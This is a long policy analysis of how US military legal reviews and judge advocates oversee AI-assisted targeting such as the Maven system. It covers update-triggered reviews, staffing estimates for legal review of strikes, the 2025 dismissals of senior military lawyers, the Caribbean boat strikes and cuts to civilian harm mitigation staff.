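The request comes with a technical file. Under the Navy's rules, the file lists the weapon's parts and describes how it works, how forces plan to use it, and its expected effects on people and objects. It also includes test results and compares the weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons that have already passed review.

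The lawyer then considers three questions:

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits, such as lasers designed to cause permanent blindness?

Most weapons pass, because there is some lawful way to use them. The lawyer next looks for restrictions on that type of weapon and checks the planned use against them. The lawfulness of a particular attack is generally a separate matter, which the Air Force leaves to the unit that uses the weapon.

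The lawyer who reviews a weapon acts as an adviser. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the lawyer, acting alone, generally can't impose conditions on the weapon's use, but can recommend training or rules of engagement for others to issue. When the institute asked whether a reviewer's decision was binding, the Department replied only that acquiring an unlawful weapon would be inconsistent with its policy.

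All three services keep the opinions on file, and their lawyers often share them. The public rarely sees them, because they contain confidential legal advice and sometimes classified information or trade secrets. Outsiders therefore can't count the reviews or judge their quality.

Under Department of Defense Directive (DoDD) 3000.09, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the legal review. The 2023 version set up a working group that advises on which weapons need these officials' approval, according to Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so a program that only ranks targets for people to consider would normally fall outside it.

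### Why the United States reviews weapons without a treaty duty

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not.

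US weapons reviews are older than the treaty. During the First World War, the Army's Judge Advocate General's office gave an opinion that new armor-piercing ammunition was lawful. In 1974, three years before Article 36 existed, the Department issued an instruction requiring reviews.

Some lawyers argue that the United States has a legal duty to review weapons anyway. One argument relies on customary law, the rules that bind states because they generally follow them and regard them as law. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) says that Article 36 arguably reflects such a rule. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) sets out the difficulties with that view. Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. Among states outside the protocol, only Israel and the United States are known to do so, and the United States has expressly denied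 that Article 36 is customary law.

The other possible legal basis for requiring reviews is the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law of war, which does bind the United States. Buchan thinks this duty requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. McKee and Colclough also think such general duties imply some responsibility to assess new weapons. This argument is stronger than the argument from customary law because it doesn't depend on how many states carry out reviews. But it supports a narrower duty than Article 36, which applies from the earliest study of a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state.

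The US position matters for AI in two ways. First, the Department treats the review as its own policy, so it could narrow the requirement without, in its view, breaking international law. Second, US policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, while Article 36 also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare. The Department said in 2017 that it had no specific requirement to review new methods, although its lawyers advised on them where appropriate.

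### Whether the cuts affected the reviews

The cuts to the civilian harm program probably had little direct effect on weapons reviews, because the program's staff have no role in those reviews under the services' published procedures. The dismissals of the Army's and Air Force's top lawyers are more relevant, because both men were formally responsible for their services' reviews and their successors now supervise the offices that write the opinions.

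Those offices could keep working without a confirmed chief. The Air Force had already delegated authority to review weapons to the director of its Operations and International Law Directorate, so reviews could have continued during the service's long wait for a new Judge Advocate General. The Navy's loss of about a fifth of its civilian legal staff could have slowed its reviews, but no public breakdown shows whether any of the staff it lost worked on them.

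Hegseth's March 2026 memo leaves unclear who should do the reviews in future, because it gives the law of war to Judge Advocates General and acquisition law to general counsels. A general counsel could argue that a review is part of acquisition, while a Judge Advocate General could argue that the reviewing lawyer's three main questions all concern the law of war.

The Judge Advocates General have the better claim to weapons reviews. Each list in the Department of War memo ends with a catch-all for any subject that a service secretary, a law or a regulation assigns to that side, and existing service regulations assign most weapons reviews to the Judge Advocates General. Those reviews should stay with them unless the regulations change.

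But a service secretary could rewrite them without breaching DoDD 5000.01, which requires only that an authorized attorney conduct the reviews. The Department's 1974 instruction gave the reviews to Judge Advocates General, but a 1996 directive let either a Judge Advocate General or a general counsel conduct them.

A transfer would move the reviews from lawyers whose independence is protected by statute to lawyers under a political appointee, extending the influence that political appointees already have. In the Air Force, the general counsel's office reviews the weapons in special access programs. The Department's general counsel is responsible for DoDD 2311.01, the directive that requires reviews of modified weapons. In 2017, that office also had to provide guidance on significant legal issues in weapons reviews, including those on autonomy.

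It is not publicly known whether any reviews have moved since the memo. No one has published figures on how many reviews take place, how long each one takes or how often lawyers send a file back for more tests. The services could probably compile some of these figures from their permanent files, and an inspector general could compare the years before and after 2025.

The clearest complaint about delay comes from McKee and Colclough, who call the Army's central reviewing office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with changes at the front. They do not blame the dismissals or a loss of staff, and they write that the system has served the force very well so far.

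Reviews could also weaken if lawyers receive poorer evidence. Assaad and Dorsey argue that the rush to field military AI has often led developers to sideline testing. They describe a trend across several militaries but give no figures for US programs. If they are right, a lawyer could follow every step of the procedure and still approve a system based on tests that provide little evidence of how it performs in a city.

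### Whether software that recommends targets is a weapon

The services' definitions of a weapon mostly concern things that cause harm directly. The Air Force defines one as a device designed to kill, injure or disable people, or to destroy or damage property. The Army's 1979 regulation counted a component as part of a weapon system only if it had a direct injuring or damaging effect. The Army's September 2019 regulation also covers cyber weapons, according to its GlobalSpec catalog entry, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019).

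Maven fits none of these categories well. It doesn't injure anyone itself, and it isn't what the Air Force calls a cyber capability, a program intended to disrupt or manipulate an adversary's information or networks. The best argument for including it is that the Air Force defines a weapon system to include all the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. But a missile doesn't need Maven to work, because a crew can fire it at coordinates from any source.

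Lawyers who want reviews to cover such software have proposed three ways to do it.

The narrowest approach is to ask whether the software is an integral part of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor installed in a missile, which they say reviewers should examine along with the missile. Buchan applies the same reasoning to Iron Dome, Israel's air defense system, because it identifies and intercepts rockets in one unbroken process. With Maven, people decide what to attack partway through the process, which makes it hard to treat the software and the missile as one system.

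Buchan also uses the broader category of "means of warfare", which covers equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack even if it isn't a weapon. He concludes that the category includes Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which picks out buildings and other structures. It would not include software that only maps terrain. Maven would need a review under this test, but the test comes from Article 36, and US policy doesn't require reviews of means of warfare.

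In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja focus less on what category software falls into than on what it does, and they favor reviewing it if international law regulates any of its functions. Sari and Evans's *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (2026) offers a useful distinction between factual and legal determinations. Labeling an object as a truck is a factual determination, while deciding whether the truck is a military objective is a legal one. Software that schedules maintenance does neither. When a program makes a legal determination, the people using it remain responsible for getting the law right.

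This last approach suits US forces best, because the Department could adopt it as policy without accepting Article 36. The Department would also have to change the questions reviewers ask. A target-ranking program causes no injury itself and belongs to no prohibited class, so it would probably pass the current three questions even if a tenth of its recommendations were wrong. As a remedy, Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that reviews include distinction, proportionality and precautions when a system makes targeting-law assessments itself.

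Even a formal legal review might not prevent the misuse of an AI system. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, because the main problem was how the Israeli military used them. A review can establish that a program works well when analysts have an hour per target, but it can't ensure that they get that much time in practice.

### When an update needs a new review

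A bomb's design may stay the same for years, but developers can retrain an AI model on new data in days. Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier has to keep changing the system to maintain its performance. A legal review at a fixed point in the purchase is poorly suited to such systems.

Most of the proposed tests for whether a modified weapon needs a new review depend on the size of the change. Under the Army's rule, as McKee and Colclough describe it, soldiers invalidate the original opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. Buchan asks whether the change is material. In his examples, making a drone lighter to save fuel needs no new review, but altering defensive cyber software so that it can pursue an enemy into its own networks does. Vestner and Borgesano take a similar test from the *Tallinn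 Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. The test separates significant changes from minor ones that don't alter a tool's operational effects.

Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review before deployment is no longer enough for systems that can change afterwards, and that continuous or repeated reviews may be necessary. Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their time in service, according to its official guide. Buchan, however, rejects a general duty of continuous review.

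The material-change and continuous-review positions are closer than they appear. Nobody can tell whether retraining has made a material difference without testing the new version, and the developer's description of an update may not reveal it. A standard based on material change therefore works only if someone tests every version and tells a lawyer when the results shift, which is already a light form of continuous review.

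Changes in use can matter as much as changes in code. Assaad and Dorsey cite Maven, which operators adapted from video analysis to targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a system can come to be used in ways its reviewers did not approve. The Air Force's instruction already requires a new review when forces use a weapon in a way that earlier reviewers did not reasonably contemplate. But that rule would not have helped if nobody regarded the original video tool as a weapon.

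### An example with monthly updates

Suppose a command uses a program that ranks buildings by how likely they are to store missiles, and the supplier delivers a new version each month. The table shows how each reading of the rules applies to six versions. The second column follows the most likely US reading, in which the program is not a weapon. The next two columns apply if a service has decided to treat the program as part of a weapon system.

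| Version | Not a weapon | Army test: substantial change | Air Force wording: any modification | Buchan: material change | Continuous review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: first release | No review | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| February: faster display | No review | No review | Review | No review | Brief check |
| March: retraining to spot camouflaged stores | No review | Unsettled | Review | Depends on test results | Review |
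| April: lower score needed to list a building | No review | Arguable | Review | Arguable | Review |
| May: ranking of individual people as well | No review | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| June: link to a drone that attacks the top target unaided | Review | Review | Review | Review | Review |

Under the most likely US interpretation of the rules, the program would not need a weapons review until June, when its link to the drone makes it part of an autonomous weapon. Senior officials might then also have to approve it. By then, the program would have influenced strikes for five months.

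The Army's rule is unclear on cases like the March version. The program still looks for missile stores, so its intended use is the same, but it may now mistake other covered buildings for them. McKee and Colclough recommend that the Army decide when retraining an autonomous system on an enemy's new tactics requires a new review.

April's change could be the most dangerous of the first four updates, even though a developer might describe it as a change of settings. Suppose the January list had 200 buildings and 5% were wrong. If the lower threshold adds another 200 and 20% of those are wrong, the number of mistaken entries rises from 10 to 50. The program still has the same purpose and looks for the same kind of target, so a test focused on intended use could miss the increase in errors.

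The Air Force's wording would cover every change because its exemption for minor modifications applies only to cyber capabilities. But ten such programs would produce 120 reviews a year, including some for changes as trivial as February's. A workable rule would probably require tests of every version, and review by a lawyer if the version's error rate, types of target or role in an attack had changed.

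### Proposals for reviews near the front

At a May 2025 symposium on the future of warfare, participants considered a scenario in which an enemy put tires on tanks so that autonomous weapons would fail to recognize them. Troops would need a software update within hours, but under the Army's current process, a headquarters office would first have to review the update if it counted as a substantial change.

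McKee and Colclough suggest three remedies. Unit lawyers could conduct preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval, with more authority delegated during combat operations. Headquarters could instead review the basic system once and let lawyers at the regional level review modifications. The Army could also create a faster review board at headquarters that uses AI to help identify urgent cases.

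The Air Force already does something similar for cyber capabilities. Its headquarters can delegate those reviews to lawyers at its major commands, who must send back a copy of each one. According to Vestner and Borgesano, Germany goes further and reviews cyber tools as part of planning an operation, which they think could be a useful model for AI.

The first two remedies would require a brigade's judge advocate in the field to know what the developers changed, whether the tests covered the local terrain and what new mistakes the system might make. Buchan warns that commanders and their legal advisers may lack this knowledge and may be unable to reach the engineers who have it. The lawyer would also be judging an update that their own commander wanted that night, and refusing it would be harder from inside the unit than from an office in Washington.

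The Army would therefore need more lawyers with both operational and technical training, and a quick way for them to get a second opinion. The March 2026 memo could free some judge advocates for this work, while the loans to the Justice Department take others away. None of the three remedies would extend legal review to a program like the one in the example before June, because they all concern weapons and don't change the Army's definition of a weapon.

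## Whether lawyers can still affect AI-assisted strikes

Weapons legal reviews probably don't cover software that only ranks targets, so the first lawyer to see Maven's output may be the judge advocate advising on the strike. That lawyer can still affect the strike, because commanders usually follow legal advice. But the advice matters less when targets arrive faster than anyone can question them, or when officials in Washington have already settled the legal question.

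### The lawyer's place in a strike cell

A strike cell is a small team in an operations center that watches possible targets and directs attacks on them. Army doctrine requires the legal adviser to have "a dedicated seat in the operations center" (Maurer, 2025, *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?*). The lawyer follows events from there and advises on targeting and the rules of engagement. According to US Air Force doctrine, lawyers in an air operations center also help develop the target list and the daily order that assigns aircraft to missions. Experts said in Fox News' *Did military lawyer witness Venezuela double tap boat strike* that US counterterrorism missions also normally include a military lawyer.

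On Maven too, the lawyer works from the same material as everyone else. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a possible target appearing inside a yellow box on live video. A user can compare nearby aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike before ordering the attack. People check the software's labels during this process, but CSIS doesn't describe a separate step for a lawyer, so the cell's own procedures have to provide one.

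Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and a box on a screen doesn't show which of them support the label. Before a strike, a lawyer in the cell can ask how old the imagery is, who checked the label, and what else might explain what the cameras show. The lawyer can also ask whether a smaller weapon or a later hour would endanger fewer people, and whether it is reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel in the chairman's office, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask that last question too.

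The lawyer can then advise that the strike is lawful, that it would be lawful with changes, that it would be unlawful, or that the staff need more information, but the commander decides. Current and former judge advocates told Bertrand (*How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits*) that they can formally record a dissent but can't stop a commander from going ahead.

In practice, lawyers have more influence than this suggests. ISRF's *Almost divine power* (2021) draws on interviews with military lawyers, some of whom described being called to operations rooms in the middle of the night and asked for their bottom line. One recalled being "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". But if a commander treats legal advice as clearance, and the lawyer assumes that analysts have checked the software's label, they may approve a target that nobody has really questioned.

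### Limits that existed before 2025

Dan Maurer, a retired Army judge advocate, argued in March 2025 that lawyers outside the Pentagon had never been in a good position to block unlawful orders. In the first of two situations he compares, a division commander is considering an order of her own. Her lawyers work alongside the staff who drafted it and can tell her if it is unlawful before she issues it.

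In the second case, she doubts that an order from above is lawful, though military law presumes that it is. Her lawyer represents the Department, so she has no confidential lawyer of her own, and a lawyer who advises her on disobeying could be accused of helping her commit a crime. Military defense lawyers can't advise her until someone has started proceedings against her. Her lawyer can only refer the question to the lawyer at the next headquarters up, and so on until it reaches whoever advises the person who gave the order.

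Maurer concludes that the only proper way for a lawyer to counsel against an unlawful order is to advise the person who issues it. But no law requires lawyers at tactical headquarters, so a defense secretary could remove them with a directive. They became common there only after investigations of the 1968 My Lai massacre and reforms in the 1980s.

Maurer's first situation applies to the lawyers at Central Command, because a commander there who approves a target from Maven's list is issuing the order. The second applies to a squadron or artillery unit that receives the target. Its crews must still call off an attack if they see that the target is unlawful, but its lawyer, if it has one, can do little about the order itself except call the lawyer at the next headquarters.

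Two former government lawyers give a more favorable account of those calls in Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*. They write that in recent decades, lawyers at the combatant commands could consult closely with Pentagon lawyers even during fast-moving operations. Lawyers also took part throughout planning, which gave them informal influence, since planners may not propose something they know the lawyer will object to.

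Maurer describes the same chain of calls, so the disagreement is mostly about how much protection the chain gives. It works if the senior lawyers who receive the calls are willing to press an objection and their superiors will listen. The events of 2025 put both conditions in doubt.

### How dismissals at the top could affect advice lower down

The February 2025 dismissals left this chain intact because the Judge Advocates General are not part of it. In Maurer's example, each command's lawyer calls the next, and the last call goes to the chairman's legal counsel or the Department's general counsel. If the dismissals affect strike advice, they would more likely do so through lawyers' careers.

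The Judge Advocates General lead the corps in which military lawyers hope to be promoted. Cohen (2025), an Army officer studying law, described a tension between ethically hazardous situations and judge advocates' career hopes. The article appeared a month before the dismissals, so the tension predates them, but a lawyer who has just seen two chiefs removed has more reason to worry about it.

A lawyer can also lose a particular job. In The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025), Todd Huntley, a former Navy judge advocate who advised special operations task forces, said that a lawyer the commander sees as always saying no would typically be reassigned. Reassignment does less damage to a career if the corps' leaders respect the lawyer for objecting.

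Hegseth's March 2026 memo would have lawyers' performance rated within a single legal chain, which could keep an annoyed commander from hurting their ratings. But if the chief of that chain dislikes objections, lawyers would have no one else to turn to.

The best evidence of fear among military lawyers comes from Bertrand's October 2025 reporting for CNN. Two serving judge advocates said they were increasingly nervous about giving independent legal opinions because they might be fired. Sources also said Hegseth's staff had asked candidates for the top legal posts more about Covid vaccine requirements and transgender troops than about how they interpreted the law.

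Bertrand also reported that in the weeks before Hegseth fired him, Lieutenant General Berger had questioned the use of Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement, and his office had questioned the mass firing of recently hired employees. The Department's acting general counsel told Berger to stop meddling in state affairs. This is the closest thing to a public link between a dismissal and particular legal advice, but neither question concerned strikes, and the timing doesn't prove why Hegseth fired him. A week before the dismissal, a social media account had accused Berger of defying Hegseth's policy on diversity programs, which the Army denied.

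Other lawyers were less worried. One Army judge advocate told Bertrand that top military lawyers are usually unable to stay out of politics. A Navy judge advocate gave a selfish reason for honest advice: a later administration may look at what lawyers approved. Retired senior judge advocates said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* that lawyers have an "expedited" way to raise objections and will use it.

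A few anonymous interviews can't show how many of the services' thousands of judge advocates are afraid. No one has published an example of a lawyer who changed advice on a strike because of the dismissals.

### The boat strikes as a test

The best-documented test of legal advice since the dismissals is the campaign against boats that the administration says carry drugs. It began on September 2, 2025. Over nearly 11 months, US officials posted 63 videos showing the deaths of 221 people (Walsh, *Killing Spree*). The strikes have continued, and one on November 30, 2026, killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

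The dispute in this case is about whether US forces may legally attack suspected smugglers at all, not about AI. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many legal experts reply that smuggling drugs is a crime and that the people on the boats are civilians. In September 2026 a United Nations expert said the strikes may be war crimes (Campbell, 2026, *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*).

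The most important known objection came before the first strike. In August 2025 Marine Colonel Paul Meagher, the top lawyer at Southern Command, raised legal concerns, according to an NBC News report cited by The Independent. The Independent adds that such operations usually proceed based on that lawyer's opinion, although higher officials can overrule it. According to Raw Story, six sources told NBC that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel overruled the objection, which included a warning that the strikes could "legally expose" service members.

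Bertrand reported that lawyers in the Department's general counsel's office also had concerns. Former officials said the office's top expert on international law, who was about to move to a job at NATO, had been left out of the discussions.

The Department disputes all this. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said that "no lawyer involved" had questioned the legality of the strikes. The NBC account is more convincing because it has several sources and identifies a particular officer and month. Parnell's statement might still be technically true if the Department did not count the lawyers who objected as "involved".

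Military lawyers had some part in the decision. Charles Young, who was the Department's acting general counsel while the Justice Department was writing its opinion, told senators that an interagency group that included the chairman's uniformed lawyers had worked on the justification. According to a retired senior judge advocate quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the services' Judge Advocates General would normally have little say in such a policy. Keeping Berger and Plummer in their jobs might therefore not have changed the outcome.

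The Justice Department's opinion left little room for further objections. An executive order of February 2025 binds everyone in the executive branch to the legal views of the president and the attorney general. In November 2025 Brigadier General Widmar, then the chairman's legal adviser, told General Caine that only the Office of Legal Counsel could decide whether the president's orders were lawful. He also advised that officers who conclude that an order is illegal should consider asking to retire, according to Bertrand and Cohen's *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire*.

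Maurer said this gets the duty wrong. He thinks an officer who is confident that an order is unlawful should try to have it changed, disobey it if that fails, and report it. McPherson, a lawyer, described a middle course to Defense One (2025), which is to document any unsound advice and offer to draft legal guidance for the commander to send to superiors. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command and had reportedly expressed concerns about the strikes, retired early without publicly giving a reason.

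The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law blames both the removal of senior lawyers, which it says left a "decapitated legal chain", and the requirement to follow the Justice Department's opinion. The evidence for the second cause is stronger. Meagher objected six months after the dismissals, so the dismissals had not silenced the command's most important lawyer. The objection failed because officials above the command could overrule it, and the statutes on lawyers' independence do not forbid that.

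On September 2, Admiral Bradley directed the first boat strike from an operations center at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The Intercept reported that he consulted his command's top lawyer before the first missile and again before a second strike about 45 minutes later, which killed two survivors clinging to the wreck. According to a lawmaker, Bradley said in a classified briefing that the lawyer had called the second strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected after an initial debate. The lawyer's account is not public.

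The Department's law of war manual describes attacks on shipwrecked people as "dishonorable and inhumane". An official said Bradley did not see the men's waving as a surrender, but four former judge advocates rejected that explanation. The Former JAGs Working Group said the reported orders amounted to "war crimes, murder or both", according to the ABA Journal. If Bradley's account is accurate, a lawyer was in the room and had 45 minutes to think, but did not prevent an attack that the manual appears to forbid. In October, US forces rescued two survivors of another strike and sent them home, but it is not known whether legal advice influenced the change.

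Lawyers probably have more room to object to an AI-assisted strike in a war like the one with Iran. Officials in Washington can issue a legal opinion that US forces may attack a group or a country, but that opinion can't establish that a particular building is a missile store. A judge advocate can therefore doubt the evidence about the building without contradicting the president's view of the law, although finding time to examine that evidence is difficult.

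### How much time each target gets

CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. By comparison, former Army lawyer Margaret Donovan advised on more than 1,000 airstrikes and other attacks over two deployments against Islamic State, according to her Just Security contributor page.

If each target needed 30 minutes of legal review, reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would take 500 lawyer-hours, or about 42 lawyers working 12-hour shifts. The 30 minutes is an assumption. A well-documented radar station may need less time, and an apartment building much more.

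This first estimate is too high because lawyers can review planned targets weeks ahead. If 800 of the 1,000 targets were planned, reviewing them would take 400 hours. Over four weeks, that is about 14 hours a day, which two lawyers could manage. Lawyers would need to review only the 200 new targets at the pace of the war.

The table shows how much the result depends on the share of new targets. The last column assumes four lawyers are always on duty.

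| Share of targets that are new | New targets in 24 hours | Lawyers on duty at once, at 30 minutes each | Minutes per new target with four lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 21 | 6 |
| 50% | 500 | 10 or 11 | 12 |
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 29 |
| 5% | 50 | 1 | 115 |

The actual share does not appear to be public. It was probably low on the first day, because planners had time to prepare, and higher later as they ran out of planned targets and Iranian forces moved. Lyngaas reported that General Kurilla said Central Command's system could "dynamically prosecute" over a thousand targets a day. If he meant dynamic targeting as doctrine defines it, the command built a system for the top row of the table, but he may have meant only that the system works quickly.

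A drawback of early review is that the facts can change before the strike. The strike on a school in Minab, which former officials blamed on stale data, is a reason to check planned targets again. Rechecking 800 planned targets for ten minutes each would add 133 hours of work. Doing this and reviewing the 200 new targets would require about ten lawyers on duty at once, roughly half the first estimate.

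Ten lawyers at a time, or 20 on shifts, is a small number for services with thousands of lawyers but a large one for a modern targeting cell. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven in Army exercises had matched an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Adding ten lawyers would increase the staff of such a small cell by half. A lawyer in a smaller cell also has fewer people to ask where a piece of information came from.

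### Proposals to take the lawyer out of the path

Some Army lawyers would address the shortage of time by taking the lawyer out of certain strikes. Major Matthew Smith, a judge advocate and former tank platoon leader, proposes this in *Empowering Army Leaders*, a 2026 article for artillery officers. The sequence would change from sensor, lawyer and shooter to sensor and shooter, and commanders would receive enough legal training to make the legal judgment themselves.

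The main reason is survival in a war against a well-equipped enemy. A radio message to a lawyer at a command post gives off a signal that can help the enemy find the unit. Communications may also fail, and a unit that waits for advice can lose its chance to fire. Smith adds that the lawyer is often in the wrong place. At the Army's National Training Center, brigade lawyers are rarely in the forward command posts that control much of the fighting. One brigade commander said that if the lawyer did the job properly beforehand, there would be no law of war questions during the battle.

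Smith wants to keep legal advice. The plan would put more judge advocates in teaching jobs, place training teams at major commands, and replace lectures with practical exercises. Smith concedes that the plan contrasts with the Geneva Conventions' requirement that legal advice be "reasonably accessible".

The idea did not originate with Hegseth. Smith relies on a January 2025 article in *Military Review* by Beagle, Berger and Einhorn, who wrote that commanders must be confident they can analyze the law of war without a judge advocate. Berger appears to be the Joseph Berger whom Hegseth dismissed a month later.

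*Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) describes a broader effort by some US military lawyers to prepare the law of war for a conflict with an enemy such as China. Like General Pede, the former Army Judge Advocate General, these lawyers object to the stricter policies of the counterterrorism years. They want commanders to have more discretion and be able to act faster. Supporters regard this as a modest return to what the law requires, but Modirzadeh sees a far-reaching change that could lead to extraordinarily high numbers of civilian deaths.

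The biggest practical problem with Smith's plan is training. Professional military education includes at most a few hours on the law of war, according to War on the Rocks, and Smith agrees that current instruction is inadequate. If the Army removed the legal step first and improved training later, commanders would have neither a lawyer nor the knowledge to do without one. Even good legal training wouldn't help a captain understand why software had labeled a particular truck as a rocket launcher. A lawyer may not know either, but having to satisfy a second person gives the captain a reason to find out.

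Smith's argument about radio signals also hardly applies to strikes directed from far away. For example, the people on a boat in the Caribbean were not trying to locate the operations center at Fort Bragg. The plan makes more sense for an artillery unit under fire than for a headquarters working through a target list from Maven. The headquarters can usually reach a lawyer and often has time to do so.

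Hegseth wants more judge advocates in the field, which would move lawyers in the other direction. But a current official told Bertrand that they would come from the Pentagon, which could leave fewer senior lawyers for those in the field to call when a commander disagrees with them.

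## Whether civilian harm staff changed strike decisions and whether software can replace them

Before the cuts, Central Command had civilian harm staff working on targets. It told Hegseth that these staff made its strikes more accurate, but nobody measured by how much. The Center has since built software for some of this work. The only published result shows that the software saves time, but doesn't show whether it finds the civilians.

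### Work before a strike

Much of the staff's work aimed to prevent misidentification. A 2013 Joint Staff study found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, although the military had put more effort into limiting damage around correctly identified targets. The Government Accountability Office's *Civilian Harm* (2024) describes the study.

AI can repeat this error without malfunctioning. If Maven combines an old record of a missile store with new imagery of the same building, it can give the exact coordinates but still mislabel the building.

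Civilian environment teams were the first check against old records. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) called for teams of two in most combatant commands, eventually growing to four, such as an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. They would begin with existing intelligence, then add public sources and information from civil society groups and foreign governments. These outside sources matter most for catching errors already in the military's database, because a second search there would return the same old record, while an aid group's list of clinics might not match it.

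The teams would also trace indirect effects. A strike on a power line, for example, can stop the pump that supplies a hospital with water.

A team's correction helps the software only if it reaches the data the software uses. The plan therefore required the Department's intelligence leadership to add information about civilians to the national target databases, including the locations and movements of humanitarian organizations. In February 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General rated Objective 4, which covers this work, as mostly complete. But the evidence it lists is mainly policies, standards and the choice of the Defense Intelligence Agency as lead producer, with no mention of the databases. The Department had planned a way for the teams' corrections to reach Maven, but there is no public evidence that any did.

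Red teams addressed a different problem, which is that an analyst who sees the label "missile store" first may interpret every truck outside as a missile delivery. A red team could look at the same images without the label, or write down what a school would look like from above and check for those signs. The Department of Defense planned four red team staff for each combatant command and four for each subordinate headquarters responsible for joint strikes.

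Joint doctrine adopted a weaker version of the action plan's red team. The plan defined a red team as a trained group that considers the perspective of "the civilian environment" as well as the enemy's, and it allowed improvised teams only at lower headquarters. The doctrine that the inspector general quotes calls a red team "ad hoc" and mentions only "adversaries and others". An improvised team can still ask good questions, but it is less likely than a trained one to know which mistakes a particular program tends to make.

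Commands were to train the people who would stay in targeting jobs against cognitive bias, both before deployment and again when they arrived in the region. Each command also needed a positive identification policy that separately covered the certainty required about a target's location and about its function. Software is often good at locating targets, so a single standard for overall certainty could let a precise location make up for doubt about the target's function.

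Training can still have an effect for a while after the trainers leave, because the people who took it are still at work. It is unclear which training works. The Center was supposed to review the Department's bias training during fiscal year 2025, but its report for that year doesn't mention one.

In 2024 the Center's staff also joined a working group on gaps in the method for estimating civilian harm, such as explosions set off by the first blast and people passing through the area (Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations*, 2025). This work weakens the Army's claim that the program was redundant, even for estimating civilian harm, where that claim is strongest.

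### Work after a strike

An assessment cell starts with a report of harm, which might come from US forces, an aid group or a victim's relative. Staff compare the report with strike records and decide whether US forces more likely than not caused the harm. The Center recommended this "more likely than not" standard in a paper for combatant commanders, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

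The staff then look for the cause. In June 2025 the Center ran a week-long classified course that covered misidentification and collateral effects as separate causes of harm. The two causes need different remedies. If software labeled a clinic as a missile store, someone should correct the entry and look for other errors from the same source. If the target was a missile store and the blast killed people next door, the problem may be the casualty estimate or the choice of weapon.

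Some of the evidence has to come from people. Central Command conducted its first interview under the program with a person harmed in a US operation, and the Center helped it assess whether the person was a civilian. During the 2025 campaign in Yemen, the Center advised the command's assessment cell on how to judge the reliability of local organizations that reported harm. The Center also planned to send extra staff, but the campaign ended first.

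The last step is to pass the lesson on. The Center collected observations in a shared military system, wrote ten guidance notes and put the program's training materials in an online library for Department staff. All of this can survive the cuts, but someone still has to recognize when a command's target list contains an error described in one of the notes, and tell the command.

### Evidence that the staff changed decisions

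Critics of the cuts need to show that civilian harm staff had some influence on strikes, and they probably can for Central Command. Participants in recurring classified meetings that the Center set up in January 2025 heard how the command had brought red team and civilian environment analysts into targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, the earlier campaign against Houthi forces in Yemen that began in January 2024. Defense One reported that program staff had sometimes acted as a red team, "pushing back on strikes". According to Just Security, the Center for Civilians in Conflict found that many of the program's staff across the Department had become well integrated into planning and targeting.

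None of these accounts identifies a strike that a commander canceled or changed because of the staff. Such cases would probably be classified. Without them, the evidence shows that the staff took part, but not how often they were right.

The official warnings are better evidence. In the memo that warned of more target misidentification, Central Command also wrote that the program "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". The command may have chosen those words to appeal to Hegseth, who often talks about lethality, but it was also making a practical claim about its own strikes, which it knew better than anyone in Washington did.

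The Joint Staff agreed with Central Command, which adds some weight but less than a second independent assessment would. The Joint Staff works closely with the commands, and no one has published any Joint Staff analysis supporting the warning. It did ask the inspector general to attribute the warning to the Joint Staff instead of the commands, so it was at least willing to defend the claim under its own name.

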